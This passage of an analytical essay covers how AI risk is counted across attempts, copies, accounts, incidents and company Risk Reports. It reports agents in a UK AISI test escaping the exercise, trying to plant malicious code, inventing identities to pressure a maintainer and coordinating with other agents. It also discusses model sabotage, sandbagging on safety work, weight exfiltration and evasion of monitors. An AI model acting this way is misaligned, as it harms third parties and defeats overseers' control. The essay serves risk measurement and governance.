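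A developer that tests for workforce thresholds only when it has a new model could miss all of these changes. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and a price cut alone meets neither condition. But it can also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research, which would be a better guide here. Anthropic's company-wide Risk Reports, due every three to six months, could also show a change in price or staffing.

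Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that avoids some of these measurements. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait would limit what every internal copy does, whatever a copy costs. Someone would still have to decide which models count as powerful.

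### One attempt or many

Even a threshold about a single task depends on how many times the model may try. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer. The model completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts is

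1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

The question "Can the model take over this network?" therefore has two reasonable answers. The model usually fails on a given run, but an attacker who can make ten runs has an estimated 97% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts. The 95% interval for the success rate per run is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in ten runs could be anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%.

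Real attempts also may not be independent. A defender who notices the first failed attack can block the second, and a model that makes an error about part of a network may repeat it every time. But an attacker could try ten different companies and need only one to be badly defended.

The same effect appears in mathematics, where less is at stake. On the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. The first figure is better for comparing models because it holds the budget constant, while the second better indicates what a determined user with money could achieve. A developer that set a threshold at four solved problems would have to specify which figure it meant.

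Extra attempts help most when somebody can recognise a success. If a model finds a correct proof in 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can discard the failures. An attacker also knows at once whether a break-in worked. Someone with 100 designs for a novel pathogen, two of them workable, has a much harder problem, because finding those two would require laboratory work. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on the kind of harm as well as on the attacker's budget.

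No threshold in the table specifies a number of attempts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a safety test needs an upper bound, and recommends adding a buffer for what better testing might have found. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer but dropped it in 2024, saying nobody could yet predict how large it should be. Google DeepMind gives the model extra tools and computing power during tests, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than its testers do.

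### Time horizons count single runs

METR also publishes one of the best-known measures of AI ability, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs the model several times on tasks of different lengths, scores each run separately and fits a curve to the success rates. If a model has a 12-hour horizon, a single run has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, and ten independent runs would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

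A model given ten tries at a task has a longer horizon than a model given one. As an illustration, suppose the chance of success on a task t times as long as the single-run horizon is 1/(1 + t), which gives 50% at the horizon and 80% at a quarter of it. On a task 14 times as long as the horizon, one run would succeed 1 time in 15, and ten independent runs would have a 1 − (14/15)^10, or about 50%, chance of at least one success. A model with a 12-hour horizon per run would then have a ten-run horizon of 168 hours, or about a month of working time.

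The true gain could be much smaller, because a model may lack some skill that a long task requires, and would then fail every time. But the calculation matters for a proposal in the essay about OpenAI's red line, which would have developers halt when an independent body finds that the 50% horizon has passed two months. That would replace a vague threshold with a number. On the illustrative curve, however, a model with a horizon of only 24 hours per run could already complete two-month tasks half the time if somebody ran it ten times and picked out the success. A two-month horizon would also be hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and two months of work is more than 20 times as long.

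A per-run measure suits some thresholds better than others. A company that wants to replace its staff cares about typical performance. If a project has ten successive stages and each run completes its stage half the time, the whole project succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, unless the agents can check and repeat each stage. For an attacker who needs only one success and can tell when a run has succeeded, the per-run success rate greatly understates the danger.

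### Toby Ord on inference scaling

A finished model can do more with more computing power for inference, which means running the model as opposed to training it. For example, it can try again or reason for longer before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift toward using more computing power for inference would undermine several assumptions about how to control AI.

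If developers improve results mainly by running models for longer, thresholds on training compute become a poor guide to ability, because a model trained below the limit could perform as well as one trained above it. Stolen or openly published weights would also matter less, since whoever had them would need a great many chips to get the best results. The first models to match human experts might have less impact than people expect, because each would be expensive to run and there would be few of them.

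The computing power each copy uses limits how many copies a developer can run. Suppose the invented developer's chips can run 12,000 copies at the ordinary setting, and matching a human expert takes 100 times as much computing power per copy. The developer can then run only 120 expert-level copies. A test of one instance would show that the model had crossed an expert-level threshold, but the fleet could do the work of only a small department. If engineers later cut the computing power needed for the expert setting to one-hundredth, the developer could run 12,000 expert-level copies without any further training, and a test of one instance would give the same result.

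Ord distinguishes this from inference that a developer uses during training. A company can run a model at great expense, then train a new model on the results that gives similar answers cheaply. Repeating the cycle could amount to a form of self-improvement. The ability is then in the new model's weights, so the shortage of copies may not last.

Falling prices are another reason to expect the shortage to be brief. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At the slowest rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about two years. They cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not continue.

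Google DeepMind partly agrees with Ord about stolen weights. It expects faster AI research to come from models integrated into a company's workflows, not from a model alone, and gives this as a reason against the most costly security at its acceleration threshold. But it recommends stronger security at its automation threshold, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop much more dangerous ones. Ord's argument is therefore less reassuring about governments and large companies than about individual criminals.

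Testers can also respond by giving models more computing power during evaluations, as Google DeepMind does. This keeps capability thresholds useful if testers use about as much computing power as a serious user would. Matching a state or a large company is difficult, since an evaluator is unlikely to have comparable resources. Training compute could still serve as the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommend, since a filter doesn't need to be as accurate as a final test.

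Ord's concern applies especially to a newer proposal. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers agree to a common limit on their models' ability until they can monitor them better. One of his proposed measures is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. Exame reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, for a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and that Pachocki expects unknown new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

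Perplexity comes closest of the measures discussed here to describing the weights alone. That makes it simple to compute, but it misses improvements made after the main stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could stay at the agreed score while giving each task 100 times as much computing power or expanding from 300 internal agents to 3,000. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to cover both the computing power used per task and the number of agents.

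## Misuse limits and the counting of harmful incidents

Once a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, its developer relies on safeguards to keep that help from people who would misuse it. Safeguards sometimes fail, so a limit on misuse has to state how often they may fail, either per query (one request to the model), per account or per deployment. The unit of counting also matters after harm has occurred. Some laws and company policies define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the amount of damage, and whether a series of harms reaches that number can depend on whether it counts as one incident or several.

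### From users to expected harm

A developer can estimate how many attacks to expect in a year because of its model by multiplying four factors:

- the number of users
- the share of users who intend serious harm
- the chance that the model gives such a user real help
- the chance that this help leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

Multiplying the result by the average harm per attack gives the expected harm.

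Suppose the invented developer's chat product has 10 million users, and one in 100,000 of them wants to build a biological weapon. That makes 100 people. If the model helps 5% of them, and this gives each of those five people an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, the expected number of attacks is 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. With 1,000 deaths per attack, the expected harm is five deaths a year.

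The developer knows the first factor from its own records and can test the third, but it has to guess the second and fourth. A tenfold error in either guess produces a tenfold error in the estimate. The formula is still useful for comparing limits, because each kind of limit constrains only some of the factors.

### One restricted query in 20

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to publish a limit on something close to the third factor. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The company measured this on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, which it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the criterion in December, but it no longer appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence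 Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30.

Like any per-run limit, this one permits more total harm as use grows. If the hypothetical developer grows from 10 million users to 100 million, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.005 to 0.05 a year.

The answer rate also understates the chance that someone who keeps trying will get help. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, someone who tries 14 wordings of a request has a 51% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 45 has a 90% chance. The table shows the expected attacks per year, with the other factors unchanged.

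| Users | One attempt each | 14 attempts each | 45 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every cell in the table is consistent with the same answer rate, although the highest figure is 1,800 times the lowest.

Attempts may not be independent, and an average rate doesn't show whether they are. A model that answers each of 200 restricted questions 5% of the time has the same average rate as a model that always answers ten of them and never answers the other 190. With the second model, a person whose question is among the ten gets help on the first attempt, while everyone else gets none, however often they try. If the ten questions all concern one pathogen, the model may be seriously dangerous even though its average looks acceptable.

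Results for one model can also vary greatly with the setting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in ordinary chat and at most 0.02 when users tried to jailbreak the model. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model is asked to carry out harmful tasks with tools, the rate was 0.30. This suggests that a rate measured in chat is a poor guide to the same model's behaviour as an agent. These tests covered many kinds of harm, so 0.30 was not a breach of a criterion for biology and chemistry. The 0.00 is rounded, so the true rate could be almost 1 in 200.

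The June 2026 framework replaces the old criterion with a commitment by xAI to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk" and decide whether each one, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company may offer some features only to trusted partners, or give businesses features that it withholds from mobile app users. It may also reassess a model if changes in how people use it materially increase the risk. This approach comes closer to measuring expected harm than the answer rate did, because it can account for who uses the model and how much. But the framework gives no figure for an acceptable risk, so outsiders can check less than they could in 2025.

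### Accounts and the people behind them

Suppose a weapons project needs 20 separate restricted answers. At a 5% answer rate, a person would need about 400 requests to get them, and the model would refuse about 380. A developer that limits accounts as well as the answer rate can use those refusals as evidence of misuse. If it suspends each account after ten restricted requests, a person with one account still has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer, but cannot get all 20.

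However, one person can open several accounts. Five accounts allow 50 requests, which raises the chance of at least one answer to 92%. If the same person opens five accounts with each of four developers that have the same answer rate and rule, the total is 200 requests and about ten answers. Each developer would see only a quarter of the requests, and all four would have enforced their limits correctly.

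Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. The bans cover all kinds of violations, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The figure doesn't show how many people were involved, since someone who opens ten accounts and loses them all adds ten to the total. A business customer's account, by contrast, may carry requests from thousands of users, and banning it would cut all of them off because of what one person did.

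Anthropic has used both accounts and actors as units in its research. One study of cyber misuse was based on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) instead describes "Generative Threat Groups", its label for the actors the company has observed abusing AI. The estimate of expected harm should be based on the number of actors, because intent belongs to a person or group, however many accounts they open. But a developer can see and suspend accounts immediately, while linking several of them to one actor takes investigation. If the accounts are with different developers, those companies would also have to share information.

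### 133 million chats without the filters

A developer can set strict limits on queries and accounts in its public product and still lack safeguards in another deployment. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each on average. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Many worked for vendors whose screening, according to Anthropic, could not have stopped even people with basic technical skills who wanted to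 make a known weapon.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic therefore had no record of flagged requests to alert it and could find them later only by going back to the transcripts.

Neither measuring the models' abilities nor testing the safeguards on the public product would have revealed the gap. With invented numbers, the formula shows how much such a gap could matter. Suppose the model helps the 10 million public users from before 5% of the time, and helps 50,000 contractors 50% of the time because their filters are off. If harmful intent is equally common in both groups, including the contractors raises the number of users by 0.5% and the expected number of attacks by 5%.

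Harmful intent might be more common among contractors, because someone could take the job to get access. If it were 20 times as common, the contractor platform would pose as much risk as the entire public product. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, for instance to do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

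Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

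The evidence is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but weaker for anyone who took a red-teaming job in order to misuse the model, because that person's transcripts would look like everyone else's. If five of the 378 had been malicious, and staff drew their 30 from the full 378, there was a 66% chance that they read none of the five.

Anthropic also now says that its first company-wide Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has changed its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this "quiet retroactive downgrade" in the category of known chemical and biological weapons. The models had not changed between the two assessments, but Anthropic had learned about a deployment it had left out. It said the discovery made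 it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

A second case on the same platforms shows that a correct list of deployments may not reveal who can use which model. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could also access Claude Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers.

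### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Expected harm adds up every attack, large or small. Laws on catastrophic risk mostly set a minimum size. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which applies to developers of the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Either must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

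- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of California's law set a higher limit, which a state Assembly analysis in summer 2025 gave as more than 100 deaths. xAI changed its own definition along with the law, from more than 100 deaths in August to California's wording in December.

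When legislators first passed New York's RAISE Act, it defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Amendments in 2026 rebuilt the Act on California's model, and its definition now closely follows California's.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher figure. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and doesn't mention incidents.

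| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Required |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not required |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions, any economic damage | Not required |

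California's limit is far stricter than OpenAI's for one large attack. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent that kills 60 people, the harm is above California's limit of 50 deaths and far below OpenAI's limit of "thousands". OpenAI's limit can be stricter when many small attacks add up. If the model helps 1,000 people who don't know each other, and each fatally poisons three others, the 3,000 deaths reach OpenAI's limit. But if each person's attack counts as a separate incident, none comes near California's.

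Under another test, OpenAI closely tracks a type of ability only if the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that no feasible measure could prevent it. The poisonings would pass this test, since each death is immediate and permanent. A gradual rise in fraud might not, even if losses eventually reached hundreds of billions of dollars, because banks and governments would have time to respond.

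There are good reasons to require that the harm come from a single incident. Without that requirement, a law against catastrophes would apply to almost any popular product, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will sooner or later play some part in more than 50 serious injuries, as cars and kitchen knives do. A sudden disaster can also overwhelm hospitals that could treat the same number of people over a year. But copies of one model can do a great deal of damage through many small incidents in different places, all with the same cause, and the requirement can exclude that damage.

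### One flaw, 200,000 losses

Suppose 200,000 small businesses use the same AI agent to pay their bills, and a faulty update makes the agent transfer $10,000 from each of them to an account it controls. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, and theft by a model without human oversight is one of the acts the law lists. The loss is catastrophic under the law if the faulty update counts as the incident, but not if each theft counts separately, because no single theft exceeds $10,000.

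The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specify which of these readings applies. Insurers have argued about the same problem for decades, because many policies apply their limits and deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) to each "occurrence". The standard US liability policy defines an occurrence as an accident, including continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same harmful conditions. Most US courts therefore count causes, so one cause with many victims is one occurrence, but some courts count the separate injuries or events.

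If the agent's developer has a policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $500 million limit per occurrence, the payout depends on how many occurrences the losses count as. If they count as 200,000, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one, the insurer pays $500 million. With a few very large losses the incentives are reversed, and the developer wants as many occurrences as possible so that it can collect the limit several times.

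The attack on the World Trade Center led to the best-known dispute of that kind. Two planes hit two towers about 15 minutes apart, as part of one plan. The leaseholder had $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence and claimed for two occurrences. The result depended on each insurer's wording. Courts held that some insurers owed for one occurrence, because their form defined it as all losses from one cause or one series of similar causes. In 2004 a jury decided that nine others, whose terms did not include that definition, owed for two.

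In 1996, in *Axa Reinsurance v Field*, the House of Lords held that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. By this distinction, a fault in a model's weights would be a cause, and each theft an event. The word "incident" is closer in ordinary English to "event", which would favour counting the thefts separately, although a Californian court would not have to reason this way.

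Lawmakers could avoid the uncertainty by borrowing the batch clause from product insurance, which counts all claims that result from the same defect in one batch of goods as one occurrence. For AI, the batch could be one version of a model or one update. The rule would also have to require a common defect, since otherwise every harm involving a popular model would count as a single incident, even if the causes were unrelated. It would have to cover misuse too, where the common factor may be a published jailbreak rather than an error in the update.

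Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, often add a time limit, such as counting all the damage a storm does within 72 hours as one event. This prevents an incident from growing indefinitely, but it works better for storms than for software. Under a 72-hour limit, a software fault that drained 200,000 accounts would count as one event if it took an afternoon and as dozens if it took six months.

### One test, counted five ways

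In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives enough detail to count what happened in several ways. To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between July 25 and 28, some agents left the exercise and took unauthorised actions.

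In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on the morning of July 28 and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no real-world harm as a result.

| What is counted | Number | What the number helps to estimate |
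|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 19 | How many outsiders to warn, and how much to clean up |
| Runs with such an action | 10 of 122 | How often a run goes wrong |
| Models involved | 2 of 7 | Which models need tighter control |
| Tests | 1 | How often an evaluator's precautions fail |
| Known cases of real-world harm | 0 | Whether the event reached a legal harm limit |

The count of 19 actions is a poor basis for a rate, although it makes the event look most serious. AISI says the actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent that sends ten deceptive messages in a single scheme adds more to this count than nine agents that each send one combined.

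Counting runs gives 10 in 122, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no such actions in 44 runs, though by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as 7%. The overall figure would probably have been one run in five if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and about one in 80 if it had left Mythos 5 out.

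The nine runs of Mythos 5 were not independent, because one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions given to the agent also led it to believe that there was no solution within the rules. The runs without that mistake would give a better estimate for properly designed tests, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some of those too.

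The three organisations involved also describe different parts of the event. OpenAI reports two unsanctioned actions, both by its own model. Anthropic refers to one incident, which it left out of its review of its own models' break-ins because it planned to assess those transcripts separately. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives AISI's total of 19, with the explanation that the actions reflected "a few connected behaviors". Anyone compiling a yearly total from these accounts could easily count the same actions two or three times.

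An insurer's 72-hour limit would not settle the matter either. The actions took place over parts of four days, so they could count as one event or two, depending on the hour the first one began.

### What incident databases count

Public databases also need a counting rule. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, collects reports of harms and near-harms. If a case has the same causes as a known incident, does similar harm and involves the same AI system, the database lists it as a variant under the first such incident instead of giving it a new entry. It accepts variants even if no news outlet has reported them.

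Under this rule, the 200,000 thefts would be one incident with 199,999 variants. AISI's test could be one incident or two, since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are different systems. On a strict reading, the break-ins during Irregular's tests would be a separate incident for each developer's model, despite their common cause. The rule suits the database's purpose of helping people learn what can go wrong, because repeats of a common fault don't obscure rare ones. It is much less suited to measuring how often things go wrong, because a system adds one incident to the count whether it injures one person or 10,000 in the same way.

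The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event into one entry. It labels the entry an "incident" if harm has occurred, or a "hazard" if harm is plausible but has not happened. AISI's test would probably count as a hazard, because AISI found no real-world harm.

The entry for Anthropic's August disclosures shows how much this method can miss. The OECD recorded them as a single hazard, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, with an AI-generated summary and label. The summary covers an unreleased model, recent cyber incidents and the risks of automated research. It doesn't mention the 133 million unfiltered chats or the stolen API key, each of which could have had its own entry. According to The Next Web, most of the press led with the change in Anthropic's misalignment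 rating, so a monitor that relies on the press would tend to share that emphasis.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that transparency about AI incidents will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing them. They also want reports from everyone who helps put a model into use, not only from its developer, who may never see what happens after others download it. This would reveal more harms but also produce more duplicate reports. If a developer, a cloud company and a hospital each report the same failure, a database should record it as one failure. If 300 hospitals report similar failures in the same week, it should record both the common cause and the 300 cases. Readers could count both causes and cases if each report named the model version, the deployment, the cause and the number of people harmed.

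## Company safety frameworks: from each model to the whole company

A company's safety framework sets out what it will review before it trains, releases or keeps using a model. The first frameworks required a review of each new model. Under that approach, nobody assesses the models' combined risk, and the review works badly when the company never releases its most capable model. Anthropic has gone furthest toward reviewing the whole company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still review one system at a time, although both now also review some systems that only their own staff use.

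### From safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. In October 2024 Anthropic began using the term only for the protections. It also said it would repeat its full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training.

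Under both versions, a model's level depended on what that model could do, regardless of how many people used it or what else the company was running. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had ASL-2 protections. Each may have had the right protections for its abilities, but the two levels don't measure the risk the models posed together.

Anthropic's first assessments of risk, rather than ability, also covered one model at a time. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the chance of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4. It stopped collecting evidence on August 20 and finished the report on October 26. The assessment extended to Opus 4.1, a close relative, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were both on sale before the report was finished. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 had the same narrow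 scope.

In February 2026, version 3 of the policy introduced company-wide Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes its scope as "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that the company runs only internally. But most of its analysis concerns Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and it covers the others more briefly. Concentrating on the most capable model is a sensible way to look for the worst danger, but it can understate the company's total risk.

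Anthropic rated four threats separately. It called the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that risks were low "for each" of its priority threats, but the combined risk could still be higher than "low". For example, if "very low" meant less than 0.1% a year and "low" meant between 0.1% and 1%, three threats at 0.09% and one at 0.9% would add up to 1.17%, which is above the range for "low".

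Outsiders have checked only parts of this total. METR reviewed the section on automated research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) advised readers to rely on its original review instead of the updated one. The original assessed the report as METR first received it, while the update took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

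### What a Risk Report has to cover

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, a Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if that model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic will always include internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and it may add others voluntarily.

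A public model is included however weak it is, but an internal model is included only if it is notably more dangerous than its predecessors, and only two kinds of danger count. Unusual skill in biology would not qualify an internal model, although Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats showed that people outside the company's staff can reach models through internal systems.

Anthropic applies the required analysis to each model in scope, but expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping. This saves repetition, and evidence about one model's tendencies often applies to similar models. Grouping becomes a problem if the analysis produces a single risk figure and nobody multiplies it by the number of models in the group or by the amount of work they do.

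New models can also appear between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgment to publish the analysis. Single-model reviews therefore still supplement the company-wide ones.

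### Model 2

Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on August 14, 2026, and described the company as of July 15. The company's most capable model was unreleased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this model "Model 2", found it noticeably better for many internal tasks, and used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

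A framework that required a review only before public release would never have covered Model 2. Yet sabotage is arguably a greater concern inside an AI developer than in most other places, because an internal model can affect how the company trains and tests later ones. If Model 2 introduced a flaw into its successor's training data and the successor went on sale, the flaw could reach every customer.

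Whether Model 2 was "significantly" beyond its predecessors depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general index of ability, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. The first result could justify leaving Model 2 out of the report, but the second is a strong reason to include it.

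Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use, and first ran it only in settings with better controls. According to thezvi, this early review was much shorter than a full one and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come first, since internal use may pose the greatest danger. But some of the best evidence about how a model behaves at work comes from using it internally.

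### A sum over computations

The August report defines misalignment risk as the total expected harm, after safeguards, from all misaligned computations by the covered models, which for this purpose are Mythos 5 and Model 2. This definition avoids choosing between instances, deployments and models as the unit for counting risk.

A computation here is smaller than a run, and can be as brief as the calculation that produces a single word or part of a word. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it affects the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. A computation can qualify even if the resulting answer looks harmless, but honest mistakes don't count.

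Anthropic then divides the total into parts:

total = harm by eight listed pathways + harm by other pathways + harm from engineered misalignment.

The eight pathways include withholding effort on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Engineered misalignment means misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose. The first part, which receives most of the analysis, is divided again by type of misalignment. It may be known from past behaviour, unknown but pervasive (present across a broad range of inputs), or unknown and dependent on a particular context. For each type,

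expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic rates these factors in words. It rates the chance of known misalignment as high, because it has seen it, but the expected harm and the unprevented share as low. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but safeguards only "somewhat likely" to contain it. For context-dependent misalignment, it rates the first two factors combined as low, and the unprevented share as low too. The numbers in the table are invented to roughly fit these ratings.

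| Type of misalignment | Chance it exists | Deaths if nothing stops it | Share not prevented | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 1% | 50,000 | 5% | 25 |

The total is 330 expected deaths, and more than 90% of it comes from pervasive misalignment, the type least likely to exist. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the total would fall to 60. "Very unlikely" could describe either chance, so people who agree on that description and on the other eight numbers could still reach totals that differ by a factor of more than five.

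Mowshowitz makes this objection. He calls the sum an "accounting identity", meaning it is true by definition, and says he does not know how to calculate or use it. In his view, splitting the sum by type of misalignment and then into factors doesn't help unless someone can measure the pieces.

One advantage of the definition, though, is that it adds up every computation, so a developer cannot lower its risk on paper by splitting a deployment in two or giving each job to a team of ten agents. The total is also valid whether or not copies fail together but, like any expected value, it can be the same for one disaster as for many small accidents.

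Even without numbers, the sum can reveal an inconsistency. Harm cannot be negative, so a total cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the overall risk must be at least low, as thezvi points out. Yet Anthropic wrote, as quoted by The Next Web, that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It settled on "low", the only one of the two ratings that fits its formula.

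The number of attempts affects the last factor too. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause most kinds of serious harm would probably have to try repeatedly, and that staff would probably notice at least one attempt and respond. If staff had an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, they would have a 96% chance of noticing at least one of 30. More copies would then make more attempts, but staff would also be more likely to notice one. The argument is weaker if every copy uses a method that the same monitors miss, or if the first success can't be undone. Mowshowitz is also sceptical because a dangerous attempt might look much like the lesser misbehaviour that the company already finds and tolerates.

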